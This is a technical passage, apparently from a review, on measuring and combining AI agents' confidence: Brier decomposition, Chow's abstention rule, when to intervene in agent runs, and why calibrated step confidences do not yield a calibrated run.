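How ties are counted matters for agents that state their confidence in round numbers. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts only pairs where the right decision has strictly higher confidence. Taken literally, it would give 0.61 to agent B and 0 to agents A and C, the same value as an agent whose wrong decisions always get the higher confidence.

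### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

The squares are what make an honest estimate the best policy, as Brier intended. If a decision is right with probability *q* and the agent gives it confidence *c*, the expected score is

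$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The agent can't change the last term, and the other is smallest when *c* equals *q*.

Lin and colleagues explain the link to calibration and discrimination with a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Put all decisions with the same confidence *c*ₖ in one group, and write *n*ₖ for the size of the group, *o*ₖ for its accuracy and *ō* for the accuracy over all decisions. Then

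$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. It is zero for a calibrated agent, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of all decisions that are right, called the base rate. That share is 0.8 for all four agents, so their uncertainty term is 0.160.

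| Agent | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.183 |
| B | 0.78 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.157 |

Agents C and D have almost the same Brier score, but only D would improve much with recalibration. D has good resolution, but its poor calibration cancels nearly all of the benefit, and recalibrating it would bring its score down to B's 0.126. C has no resolution, so recalibration could not give it a similar gain. Rabanser and colleagues report ECE, AUROC and the Brier score separately, but they use only the Brier score to represent predictability in their overall reliability score, so C and D would look interchangeable there.

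The uncertainty term also makes it harder to compare agents of different accuracy. An agent that is right 95 times in 100 and always gives a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.048, far better than B's, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong decisions. The Brier score therefore depends on accuracy, whereas Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of it. Forecasters often correct for this by measuring how much a score improves on the score from always giving the base rate. B's score is 21 percent lower than its baseline, while the agent that always gives 0.95 only matches its own.

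### Chow's rule and selective answering

The employee's threshold of 0.8 follows from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for a classifier that can answer or decline. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, zero for a right answer, and *λ* for declining, where *λ* is less than one half. Lin and colleagues state the rule as follows: the classifier should answer when the probability of its most likely label is at least 1 − *λ*. In the refund example, a check costs a fifth as much as an error, so *λ* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

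The threshold depends only on the costs, so the user can calculate it before seeing any labelled decisions. But comparing the agent's confidence with the threshold only makes sense if the confidence is a probability. The employee who accepted all of agent D's decisions applied the rule correctly, but the agent's confidence values were too high.

Chow's rule assumes that declining has a fixed cost. If the check repairs only half of the errors, it saves 5(1 − *p*) on average instead of 10(1 − *p*), and it is worthwhile only when confidence is below 0.6. Research on learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues trace to work by Madras and others in 2018, generalizes this by having the system pass a case on when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. The cases where the agent is least sure are not always the best ones to pass on, because the expert may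 find them just as hard.

Declining to answer when confidence is below a threshold is called selective answering, or selective prediction. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, which is the share of cases answered, and usually lowers the error rate among the answers. Agent B is wrong in 20 percent of cases when it answers all of them, but in only 5 percent when it answers just the 60 cases where its confidence is 0.95. A threshold can lower agent D's error rate in the same way, because D ranks the cases in the same order. Agents A and C can only answer every case or none.

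A language model can also apply the threshold itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence target *t* and let the model reply "I don't know" when its confidence is below *t*. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then answering has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being right exceeds *t*. For a target of 0.8, the penalty is 4 points. The refund example has the same 4-to-1 ratio, since accepting a right decision saves the 2 that a check costs, and accepting a wrong one costs 8 more than checking it.

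The paper calls a model behaviorally calibrated if it responds appropriately at every confidence target. Testers can check this by measuring accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a confidence score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that many earlier training methods rewarded abstention at one fixed level of risk, and that one method put the target in the prompt but failed to make the model behave differently at different targets. Its own method trains the model to adapt to the target, so no outside rule is needed to turn confidence into a decision. But a user who receives only an answer or an "I don't know" has to ask again if an error would become more or less serious.

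### The constant-predictor objection

Agent C is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the tasks it will get right from those it will get wrong. It is like Dawid's forecaster, who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. One might object that a low ECE is therefore not evidence that an agent's confidence is useful.

The objection is right about ECE on its own. C's confidence gives the same information as its accuracy figure. This can happen in practice, because training can lower an agent's ECE mostly by teaching it the base rate. Calibration adds something to accuracy only when confidence varies between cases and accuracy varies with it, which is a reason to report a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

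Calibration can still improve decisions when an agent reports the same confidence for every task and so can't distinguish correct answers from errors. Agents A and C both do this, but only C's confidence is calibrated. Suppose the cost of an error rises from 10 to 20, so that checking is worthwhile when confidence is below 0.9. The employee with agent C now checks everything, and the total cost is still 200. The employee with agent A sees 0.95 and accepts everything, at a total cost of 400.

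### Can a tuned threshold replace calibration?

Agent D gives a different reason to doubt that calibration is useful. An employee with labelled decisions could skip recalibration and try out thresholds instead, and any threshold between 0.85 and 0.99 would bring D's cost down to 110. On this view, an agent's confidence scores only need to rank its decisions well, and calibration only changes how that confidence is presented.

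*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing recalibration leaves the available threshold rules unchanged, because the same cases lie above the threshold once it moves along with the scores. If the user can choose the threshold freely, the best achievable result stays the same. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no decision is one such recalibration. The paper adds that its proof doesn't cover fixed numerical thresholds, searches on small samples, or rules that use probabilities and costs directly.

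Those exceptions include many ordinary uses. Suppose a few of the refunds are large, and a mistake on one of them costs 100. Checking is then worth its cost of 2 whenever the agent's chance of being right is below 0.98. With agent B, the employee sees 0.95 and checks, which avoids an expected loss of 5. With agent D, the employee sees 0.99 and accepts. The tuned threshold doesn't help, because it was fitted to errors that cost 10. To find out whether 0.99 is good enough for a large refund, the employee has to check the labelled decisions for how often D is right at 0.99, which amounts to recalibrating D.

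For a single agent, confidence values only need to rank outputs by how likely they are to be correct, provided that the consequences of errors are fixed, the set of tasks is stable and labelled data is available. Calibration matters when the consequences vary from case to case, when a user compares confidence values from different agents, or when a downstream agent receives a confidence value without the records that would explain it.

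### Errors that cancel between groups

The cancellation that Nixon and colleagues found between categories of images can also occur between types of request. Suppose agent C correctly handles 48 of 50 requests about damaged goods and 32 of 50 about late deliveries. Its confidence of 0.80 is 0.16 too low for damaged goods and 0.16 too high for late deliveries, but the ECE over all 100 decisions is zero.

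An employee who knows the accuracy for each group can accept the decisions on damaged goods, losing 20 to errors, and check those on late deliveries for 100, for a total of 120 instead of 200. A table of accuracy by type of task is a simple confidence signal, so the claim that accuracy can't show when to rely on a decision applies only to the single overall figure. An agent's own confidence is useful if it adds information that the table lacks, for example by identifying the doubtful cases among late deliveries.

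Scoring each type of request separately would reveal such errors, but it requires enough cases of each type. With 50 decisions at a true accuracy of 0.8, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about 0.06, so a gap of 0.16 can be distinguished from chance but a gap of 0.05 cannot. Lin and colleagues recommend including the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each group, which needs far fewer cases than a binned ECE. No evaluation can cover every possible grouping, so a low ECE, even within several groups, does not guarantee good calibration for any particular kind of case.

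### When equal risks call for different actions

In the refund example, a check repairs any error, but agents often work in settings where some errors are easy to undo and others are permanent. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong recipient.

A perfectly calibrated estimate of an agent's risk of failure isn't enough for a user to decide when to check its work. Suppose two runs each have a 40 percent chance of failing, a failure loses 10 points, and a check uses 2. In the first run, the agent may have opened the wrong file. A check would reveal the mistake in time for the agent to open the right one, so it would save 4 points on average, for a net gain of 2. In the second run, the agent may have sent an email to the wrong person. A check would reveal that mistake too, but the email can't be unsent, so the check would have a net loss of 2. The same check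 would have had a net gain of 2 before the agent sent the email, when the risk was also 40 percent.

The quantity that settles the matter is the intervention advantage. For an intervention *i*, such as a check or a takeover by a stronger model, and a history *h*ₜ of everything that has happened up to step *t*, Lin and colleagues define it as

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

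Here *U* is the utility of the outcome, and do(*i*) means carrying out the intervention at that point, as opposed to observing runs in which people happened to intervene. If *U* includes the cost of intervening, the intervention is worthwhile when the advantage is positive. In the refund example, the advantage of checking is 10(1 − *p*) − 2, which rises with the risk, so a threshold on confidence always gives the right decision. Chow's rule relies on the same relationship, which can fail when recoverability differs between histories.

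Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, giving the task to an expert, and quitting. This let them compute the regret of any decision rule, which is the utility it lost compared with the best of the three actions.

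A score that predicted failure had a fairly good AUROC (0.74) and calibration error (0.06). Using it to decide when to intervene still gave a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a controller trained on the outcomes of the different actions. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, the best action was to call the expert in 46 percent of cases and to quit in 48 percent. The two systems differed in several ways, so the researchers also compared scores that differed only in what they learned to predict. Regret was 0.513 for the score that learned to predict failure and 0.094 for the one that learned to predict the utility of intervening.

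They also recalibrated a confidence score with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled cases. Its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but its regret stayed at 0.318. Their proof about rankings predicts this, because they chose the thresholds again after recalibrating. The result shows that calibration can't recover information that a score lacks, but not what recalibration would do for a user who sets the threshold from costs, as the employee did with agent D.

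The offline tests assumed that a near-ideal expert would take over, but a live test on 300 new tasks used GPT-5.4 instead. The controller trained on intervention outcomes called GPT-5.4 in 35 percent of tasks and succeeded in 45 percent, while the rule based on failure risk called it in 48 percent and succeeded in 37 percent. Calling it every time succeeded in 40 percent. The practical gain was modest, because the trained controller's average utility was only 0.03 above that of quitting every task at the start. Choosing better among actions also makes little difference when none of them helps much. The advantage nearly disappeared on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model verify its answer and try again.

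Intervening when a run is predicted to fail can also lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out data from only 21 tasks. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the 2025 model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64 percent of tasks on its own and in at most 38.5 percent with the critic. Calibrating the critic's predictions with temperature scaling barely changed that result.

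To explain this, they count two effects. Intervening rescues a fraction *r* of the runs that would have failed and ruins a fraction *d* of those that would have succeeded. If a fraction *f* of runs would fail without help, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = f\,r - (1-f)\,d$$

Intervening helps on average only when *f*, the share of runs that fail, exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, *r* was about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56, so intervening would help only if more than 82 percent of runs failed. About 89 percent did, and on the full set of 202 tasks the success rate rose from 5.8 to 8.6 percent. The formula averages over all runs, so it helps in deciding whether to use a critic, but not when to intervene within a run. The two interventions were deliberately simple, and an agent might cope better with more specific advice.

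Intervention advantage is harder to measure than calibration because an ordinary record of a run contains the outcome of only the action taken. Zhang and colleagues needed an environment they could replay. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid replay by randomly choosing whether each tool call an agent proposes goes to review or runs directly, then comparing the final outcomes. In a simulated customer-support task, review improved the success rate for several kinds of order handling. In a second set of tool-use tasks, the effect varied with the capability tested and the agent. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it estimates averages over groups of similar decisions, and users have to let some risky calls run unreviewed to collect the data.

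Even with replay, trying each action only once can make the wrong one look best. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a system that learned from replayed interventions, and over three rounds of labelling the apparent best action changed at 345 of 725 points. Intervening continuously with that system lowered the benchmark score, while returning control to the agent after three repeated choices raised it on average. Zhang and colleagues found much more stable labels in ALFWorld, where repeating the actions five times changed the apparent best one at only 4 percent of the points they rechecked. The number of trials needed to estimate intervention advantage therefore depends on the environment, whereas checking calibration takes only one outcome per decision.

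## Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

It is usually clear which outcome to check a final answer's confidence against, but this is often unclear for a step in the middle of a run. A confidence of 0.9 in a search could be the probability that the search will find what the agent is looking for, that the agent will eventually complete the task, or that the task will still be achievable after the search. Each reading needs its own label, and the same confidence values can be well calibrated under one label and poorly calibrated under another.

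### Three labels for a step

Suppose an agent has to email the March invoice to a client, and it gives every step a confidence of 0.9. In run 1, it opens the February invoice by mistake, notices the error, opens the March one and sends it to the client. In run 2, it opens the right invoice, writes a suitable message, and sends both to the wrong person. It can't take the email back, so the run fails.

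| Label: 1 if... | Run 1 | Run 2 | Share of steps labelled 1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the step met its local goal | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 of 6 | 0.23 |
| the run finally succeeded | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 of 6 | 0.40 |
| success was still possible after the step | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 5 of 6 | 0.07 |

All six confidence values fall into one bin, so the ECE is the gap between 0.9 and the share of steps labelled 1. Six steps are far too few to estimate an agent's calibration. But the agent, its actions and its confidence values are the same in each row, so the differences between rows come from the label and not from chance. A recalibration map fitted to these steps would replace 0.9 with 0.67, 0.50 or 0.83, depending on the label.

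Local labels show which steps went wrong, the first in run 1 and the third in run 2, which a developer needs to know to fix the agent. Final outcomes don't show this, because they give a 1 to opening the February invoice and a 0 to opening the right one in run 2. Local labels can also be easy to obtain in some fields. Lin and colleagues point out that running tests or a type checker can partly settle whether a coding agent's step was correct.

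It can be hard to say what a step's local goal was, though, as the second search in the mistaken Curie run showed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, raises a broader objection. Long tasks have many valid solution paths, so several actions may be right at the same point, and the correctness of a single step is ill-defined. An agent could look for the invoice in the accounting folder or among last month's emails, and an annotator who expected one of these would have no good reason to mark the other wrong. Hathidara therefore wants the confidence at step *t* to track the probability that the run will succeed, given the history *h*ₜ of everything that has happened so far:

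$$c_t \approx \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds. Earlier training methods mostly rewarded agents for predicting whether the current step or answer was correct.

The final-outcome label gives the well-executed first step of run 2 a 0 because it records whether the run succeeded, not how well the agent executed the step. Under this label, the confidence at each step is a forecast of the run's outcome. If the agent opens the right invoice in 100 runs, gives each of those steps 0.9, and completes 90 of the runs, its forecasts are calibrated. But a run of fifty steps still supplies only one outcome. Hathidara acknowledges that steps of the same run share a label, so confidence intervals that treat them as separate cases are too narrow.

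The third label marks the point after which the run can no longer succeed, which in run 2 is when the agent sends the email. The label is useful for deciding when a check could still save the run, but it doesn't measure how likely success is. An agent with a one in a hundred chance of recovering gets the same label, 1, as an agent that is nearly finished.

The request for a confidence value should match the label the evaluator chooses. Hathidara explicitly asks the agent how confident it is that the whole attempt will succeed. If an evaluator only tells the agent to "state your confidence" and then scores the values against final outcomes, part of the measured error may come from the agent answering a different question.

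### Calibration of steps and of runs

These labels lead to two properties that are easy to confuse. An agent has step-level calibration if its confidence *c*ₜ is calibrated for whatever step label *Y*ₜ the evaluator has fixed. Run-level calibration concerns an estimate *R̂*(*h*ₜ) of the probability that the whole run will succeed, recorded at some checkpoint *t* during the run:

$$\Pr\big(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r\big) = r \quad \text{for each checkpoint } t \text{ separately}$$

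Lin and colleagues require this at each checkpoint separately because estimates that are too low early in a run could otherwise offset estimates that are too high later. The next section covers the problems with using ECE to score such estimates.

A user deciding whether to rely on a finished task needs a calibrated confidence for the whole run, but many agents supply only step confidences. The obvious way to combine these is to multiply them, so three steps with a confidence of 0.9 each would give the run 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. This is correct if each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the run succeeds exactly when every step does, and 0.9 is the right probability for each step. If the steps are not independent, the product can be wrong even when the other two conditions hold.

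### One coin, two steps

Lin and colleagues use a single fair coin to prove that calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run. In their example, an agent always carries out two steps, and the run succeeds only if both steps do. If the coin lands heads, both steps succeed, and if it lands tails, both fail. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each one a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at the step level. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25 for the run, but the run succeeds whenever the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 0.5.

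If the first step instead succeeds when the coin lands heads and the second when it lands tails, each step still succeeds half the time. The confidence of 0.5 in each step is still calibrated, and the product of the two confidences is still 0.25. But one of the two steps always fails, so the run never succeeds.

This is their Proposition 1: even when every step is perfectly calibrated, the product of the confidence values can be lower or higher than the run's chance of success. Both agents in the example have the same confidence values and the same accuracy at each step, but one succeeds in half its runs and the other in none, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right for both. Taking the lowest confidence, for instance, gives 0.5, which is right for the first agent but too high for the second.

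The steps of a real agent also share causes. If an agent misreads a page early on, several later steps may rely on the misreading and go wrong together, as in the first version of the example. The second version is probably rarer, but it could occur when an agent has a fixed number of tool calls and a thorough first step leaves too few for the second.

### How much dependence matters

For two steps, the size of the effect follows from one formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of all runs in which each step succeeds, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two outcomes. Then

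$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{v_1 v_2}, \qquad \text{where } v_i = p_i(1-p_i)$$

If each of two steps succeeds 80 percent of the time and the correlation between their successes is 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.72, compared with the 0.64 we would get by multiplying their success rates. If the correlation is 1, the steps always succeed or fail together, and the probability reaches its maximum of 0.80. The minimum is 0.60, which occurs when the steps never fail in the same run and their failures therefore take up 40 percent of all runs.

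For any number of steps, however they depend on one another, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure rates. The run's chance of success is therefore at least 1 minus that sum, but this is a weak guarantee. For twenty steps that each fail 5 percent of the time, the sum is 1, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

With three or more steps, the success rate of each step and the correlation between every pair don't determine the probability that the whole run succeeds. Suppose step 1 succeeds if one fair coin lands heads, step 2 if a second fair coin lands heads, and step 3 if the two coins match. Each step succeeds half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, so multiplying their probabilities gives 1/8. But step 3 succeeds whenever the first two do, so all three succeed with probability 1/4. If step 3 instead succeeds when the coins differ, the pairs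 are still uncorrelated, but the three steps never all succeed.

There is a product that is always right. It uses, for each step, the probability of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Lin and colleagues write λₜ for the corresponding probability of failure, and the chain rule of probability gives

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \cdots = Y_{t-1} = 1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

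where *R* is the probability that every step succeeds. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second step succeeds in 0.72/0.80 = 90 percent of the runs where the first did, and in only 40 percent of the others. Its overall rate is still 80 percent. The right product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the usual calculation goes wrong because it uses the overall rate for the second step.

The same formula shows why longer runs are more likely to contain an error. If every step has a 99 percent chance of succeeding when all earlier steps have succeeded, a run of fifty steps has a 61 percent chance of finishing without an error.

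Multiplying step confidences can give a miscalibrated forecast for the run even when the agent takes earlier steps into account. Suppose the agent in the example can tell how its first step went. It gives the first step 0.8, then gives the second 0.9 if the first succeeded and 0.4 if it failed. These values are calibrated at both steps and more informative than a constant 0.8. The product is now 0.72 in 80 percent of runs and 0.32 in the rest. But the runs with 0.72 succeed 90 percent of the time, and the runs with 0.32 have already failed. The product is wrong because it includes the 0.8 for the first step, whose result the agent already knows when it states its second confidence. The chain rule gives a forecast for the moment before the run starts, so a forecast made partway through has to use the known results of finished steps instead of the agent's earlier confidences in them.

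### What the bound covers

Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues limits how far the product of the overall success rates can be from the true probability. Write *p*ₖ for the overall success rate of step *k*, and *q*ₖ for its success rate when all earlier steps succeeded. Then

$$\Big|\,R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|$$

In the two-step example, *q*₂ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.8, so the error can be at most 0.1. It is actually 0.08. The proposition also connects each difference to a correlation:

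$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\sqrt{v_k\left(\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1\right)}$$

As before, *v*ₖ stands for *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ). *R*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that all steps before *k* succeeded, and *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between that event and the success of step *k*. This is the ordinary correlation between two steps only when *k* = 2.

The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so the same correlation matters more late in a run. This growth also makes the bound useless for long runs. Lin and colleagues give an example with twenty steps, each with a success rate of 0.9 after a clean start. Once the correlations reach about 0.13, the bound exceeds 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway. *q*ₖ also becomes hard to estimate, because only runs that reach step *k* without an error provide evidence about it. In this example, only about 135 of every 1,000 runs would reach the twentieth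 step without an error. Lin and colleagues suggest that fitting a confidence estimate for the whole run directly may be better if enough labelled runs are available.

The proposition also says nothing about the confidence values that an agent reports. It concerns the product of the steps' actual success rates, which an evaluator has to measure. The product of reported confidence values has a further source of error:

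$$\prod_t c_t - R = \Big(\prod_t c_t - \prod_t p_t\Big) - \Big(R - \prod_t p_t\Big)$$

The first bracket is positive when the agent is overconfident about its steps. The second is positive when steps tend to succeed together, and because it is subtracted, the two can partly cancel. Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time and the agent always states a confidence of 0.95. The product of its confidence values is 0.60 and the product of the success rates is 0.35, so the first bracket is 0.25. If shared causes raise the run's true success rate to 0.50, the second bracket is 0.15, and the product of the confidence values is only 0.10 too high.

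A product close to the run's true success rate is therefore weak evidence that the step confidences are good. If the agent learned to state 0.90, the correct confidence for each step, the product would fall to 0.35 and the estimate for the run would get worse. Positive dependence can't explain a product that is far too high, since it only makes the product too low. Lin and colleagues found positive dependence in a simulated household environment, so neither error can be ignored.

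### When a failed step can be repaired

Everything since the coin example has assumed that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, or *Y* = *Y*₁ × *Y*₂ × ... × *Y*ₜ for a run of *t* steps. Lin and colleagues call this the absorbing-failure convention, because once a step has failed, nothing can repair the run. Run 1 violates this convention, since its local labels of 0, 1, 1 multiply to 0 but the client got the right invoice. Agents that repeat failed tool calls or revise their plans often violate it too. The formulas still give the probability that every step meets its local goal, but this probability is no longer the probability of success, and it may be much lower for an agent that is good at correcting itself.

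The convention can also fail the other way. An agent might book a train and a hotel for different weekends. Each step meets its local goal, but the trip is impossible.

The third label, whether success was still possible after the step, makes the equation true by definition. Once success becomes impossible it stays impossible, so a run's labels can change from 1 to 0 but never back. After the last step, success counts as still possible only if the run has succeeded. The labels therefore multiply to 1 for run 1 and to 0 for run 2.

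This label also removes one of the two coin counterexamples. When the coin makes exactly one step fail, the run cannot succeed, so the label after the first step is always 0. A confidence of 0.5 is then miscalibrated, so the agent is no longer an example of calibrated steps with a miscalibrated product. Lin and colleagues conclude that non-composition depends on using local labels.

That goes too far if the aim is still to multiply, because the other counterexample still applies. When both steps succeed on heads, success is still possible after each step in the same half of the runs. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated at both steps, so the product is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5. Under the third label, success at a late step implies success at every earlier one, so multiplying the overall rates counts the same failures several times and can never give too high a result. The label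 does make multiplication unnecessary, because the last step's label is the outcome of the run. A confidence calibrated at the last step is therefore calibrated for the run.

Nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, and it is often hard to establish afterwards. If a run fails, someone has to find the step at which success became impossible. One successful replay from a given point proves that success was still possible there, but even ten failed replays don't prove that it was impossible. The label is also lenient. An agent that repeats the same actions until its budget runs out may have had a way to succeed until nearly the end, so a confidence of 0.9 would score well for most of the run. This leniency explains part of the low ECE of 0.07 in the table.

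The share of replayed continuations that succeed estimates the probability that this agent will succeed from this point. Run-level calibration requires that probability, so the estimate is more useful than the label.

Another way to allow for repairs is to model them. Lin and colleagues describe work by Tran-Truong and Le (2026) that treats a run as a Markov chain, in which an agent moves between a few states until it reaches success or failure. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes successfully with probability 0.6 and otherwise goes off track. From there it gets back on track half the time and otherwise fails. If *r* is the probability of eventual success from each state, then

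$$r_{\text{on}} = 0.6 + 0.4\,r_{\text{off}}, \qquad r_{\text{off}} = 0.5\,r_{\text{on}}$$

The solution is a 0.75 probability of success for an agent on track and 0.375 for one off track. Without repairs, these would be 0.6 and zero. The method produces real probabilities of success and needs only the transition rates between states, which developers can estimate from a moderate number of runs. But it assumes that an agent's prospects depend only on its current state. An agent that has opened the wrong file and one that has deleted a file it needed both get 0.375 if "off track" is the only state that covers them.

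### Combining uncertainty across steps

Most methods for combining step scores into a score for the run try to rank runs, so that failed runs tend to get higher uncertainty than successful ones, rather than estimate a probability. The simplest use the average over the steps, the worst step, or only the first or last. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) found that this choice can determine whether higher confidence goes with success or with failure. On simulated customer-support tasks for a telecom company, they scored each action of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by the probability the model gave to the action's text. The score of the first action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.23, which means that failed runs usually had the higher confidence. The average over all actions had an AUROC of 0.73. With GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, the first action did better, at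 0.61 against 0.38 for the average. Many of their intervals are wide, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the results don't support a single rule for all agents.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to the steps where an agent seems to be in trouble. The name stands for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation. Each step *i* has an uncertainty *U*ᵢ, computed from the average log-probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action, and a weight *W*ᵢ. For a run of *N* steps, the method takes the root mean square of the weighted values:

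$$U_{\text{run}} = \left(\frac{W_1^2 U_1^2 + \cdots + W_N^2 U_N^2}{N}\right)^{1/2}$$

Squaring the uncertainties gives a single very uncertain step a large effect on the result. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and all weights are 1, the result is 0.24, while the last step alone would give 0.1. If the first step's weight is 2, the result is 0.47.

The weights come from two scores that a smaller language model gives each step. One measures how far the run has drifted from the question, and the other measures how poorly the agent's action fits the environment's response. In the main version of the method, a hidden Markov model then infers from these scores whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. Zhao and colleagues trained the hidden Markov model on runs in which people had labelled these states.

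They tested the method on three sets of questions with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, its AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.81. The best method that used only one step had 0.60, 0.61 and 0.71 for the three models. The root mean square without weights had 0.58, 0.63 and 0.72, so nearly all the improvement came from the weights. The weights helped less consistently on the other two datasets. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the learned weights did slightly worse than no weights (0.778 against 0.782). They beat simpler weights based on position or distance in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but in three of those seven the difference was no more than 0.003.

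Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes accurate uncertainty at each step. This is a serious assumption for agents. Because the weight multiplies the uncertainty, the method can amplify doubt the agent already has, but it can't add much when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose the agent confidently misreads the page about Marie Curie's career, so that its first step also has an uncertainty of 0.1. Doubling the weight of that step only raises the result for the run from 0.10 to 0.14. The method also needs hand-labelled states, which may not carry over to new kinds of task. Bouchard and Chauhan had no such labels for their runs, and tested only simplified methods inspired by SAUP.

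### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

The Curie run shows a problem that no weighting of step uncertainties can solve completely. Once the agent has settled on Paris, it has little uncertainty about its next search, but it might easily have settled on another city. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when an outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin. For the decision *y*ₜ at step *t* of a task *x*,

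$$H(y_t \mid x) = \underbrace{H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)}_{\text{intrinsic}} + \underbrace{I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

The intrinsic part of a decision's uncertainty is what remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, and methods for single answers usually estimate this part. The inherited part is the mutual information between the decision and the earlier ones, which is how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one, on average. If the agent is equally likely to choose Warsaw or Paris in its first step and then always looks up the matching river, its second decision has zero intrinsic uncertainty and one bit of inherited uncertainty.

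Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Duan and colleagues instead sample ten runs. At each step of a run, they draw ten possible decisions and choose one at random to continue with, so a five-step task takes 500 model outputs. They estimate the inherited uncertainty from how much the ten candidate decisions at an earlier step differ from the one the agent followed.

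This shortcut assumes that the environment responds in the same way whenever the agent makes the same decisions, which a live website may not do. It also assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. Duan and colleagues consider this second assumption natural, but they measure similarity by comparing the text of the actions, and actions with similar text can leave the agent in different positions. In an example from their own prompts, a search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name has two meanings, while a search for "High Plains (United States)" returns the article with the answer. The current decision also cancels out of their final formula, so the estimate measures how varied the earlier candidates were, whether or not that variety affected what the agent did next.

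The theory also has a problem. The method adds up both kinds of uncertainty over all steps, and the paper argues that with enough samples the total converges to the entropy of the whole run. But the separate entropies of several decisions add up to the entropy of the sequence only if the decisions are independent, and the method was designed for decisions that aren't. In the Curie example, one choice between two cities determines everything that follows. The whole run has an entropy of one bit, but the sum over its three steps is three bits, before an adjustment for the length of the run. The score may still be just as useful for ranking runs, because it gives more weight to choices that affect many later steps, and those may well matter most.

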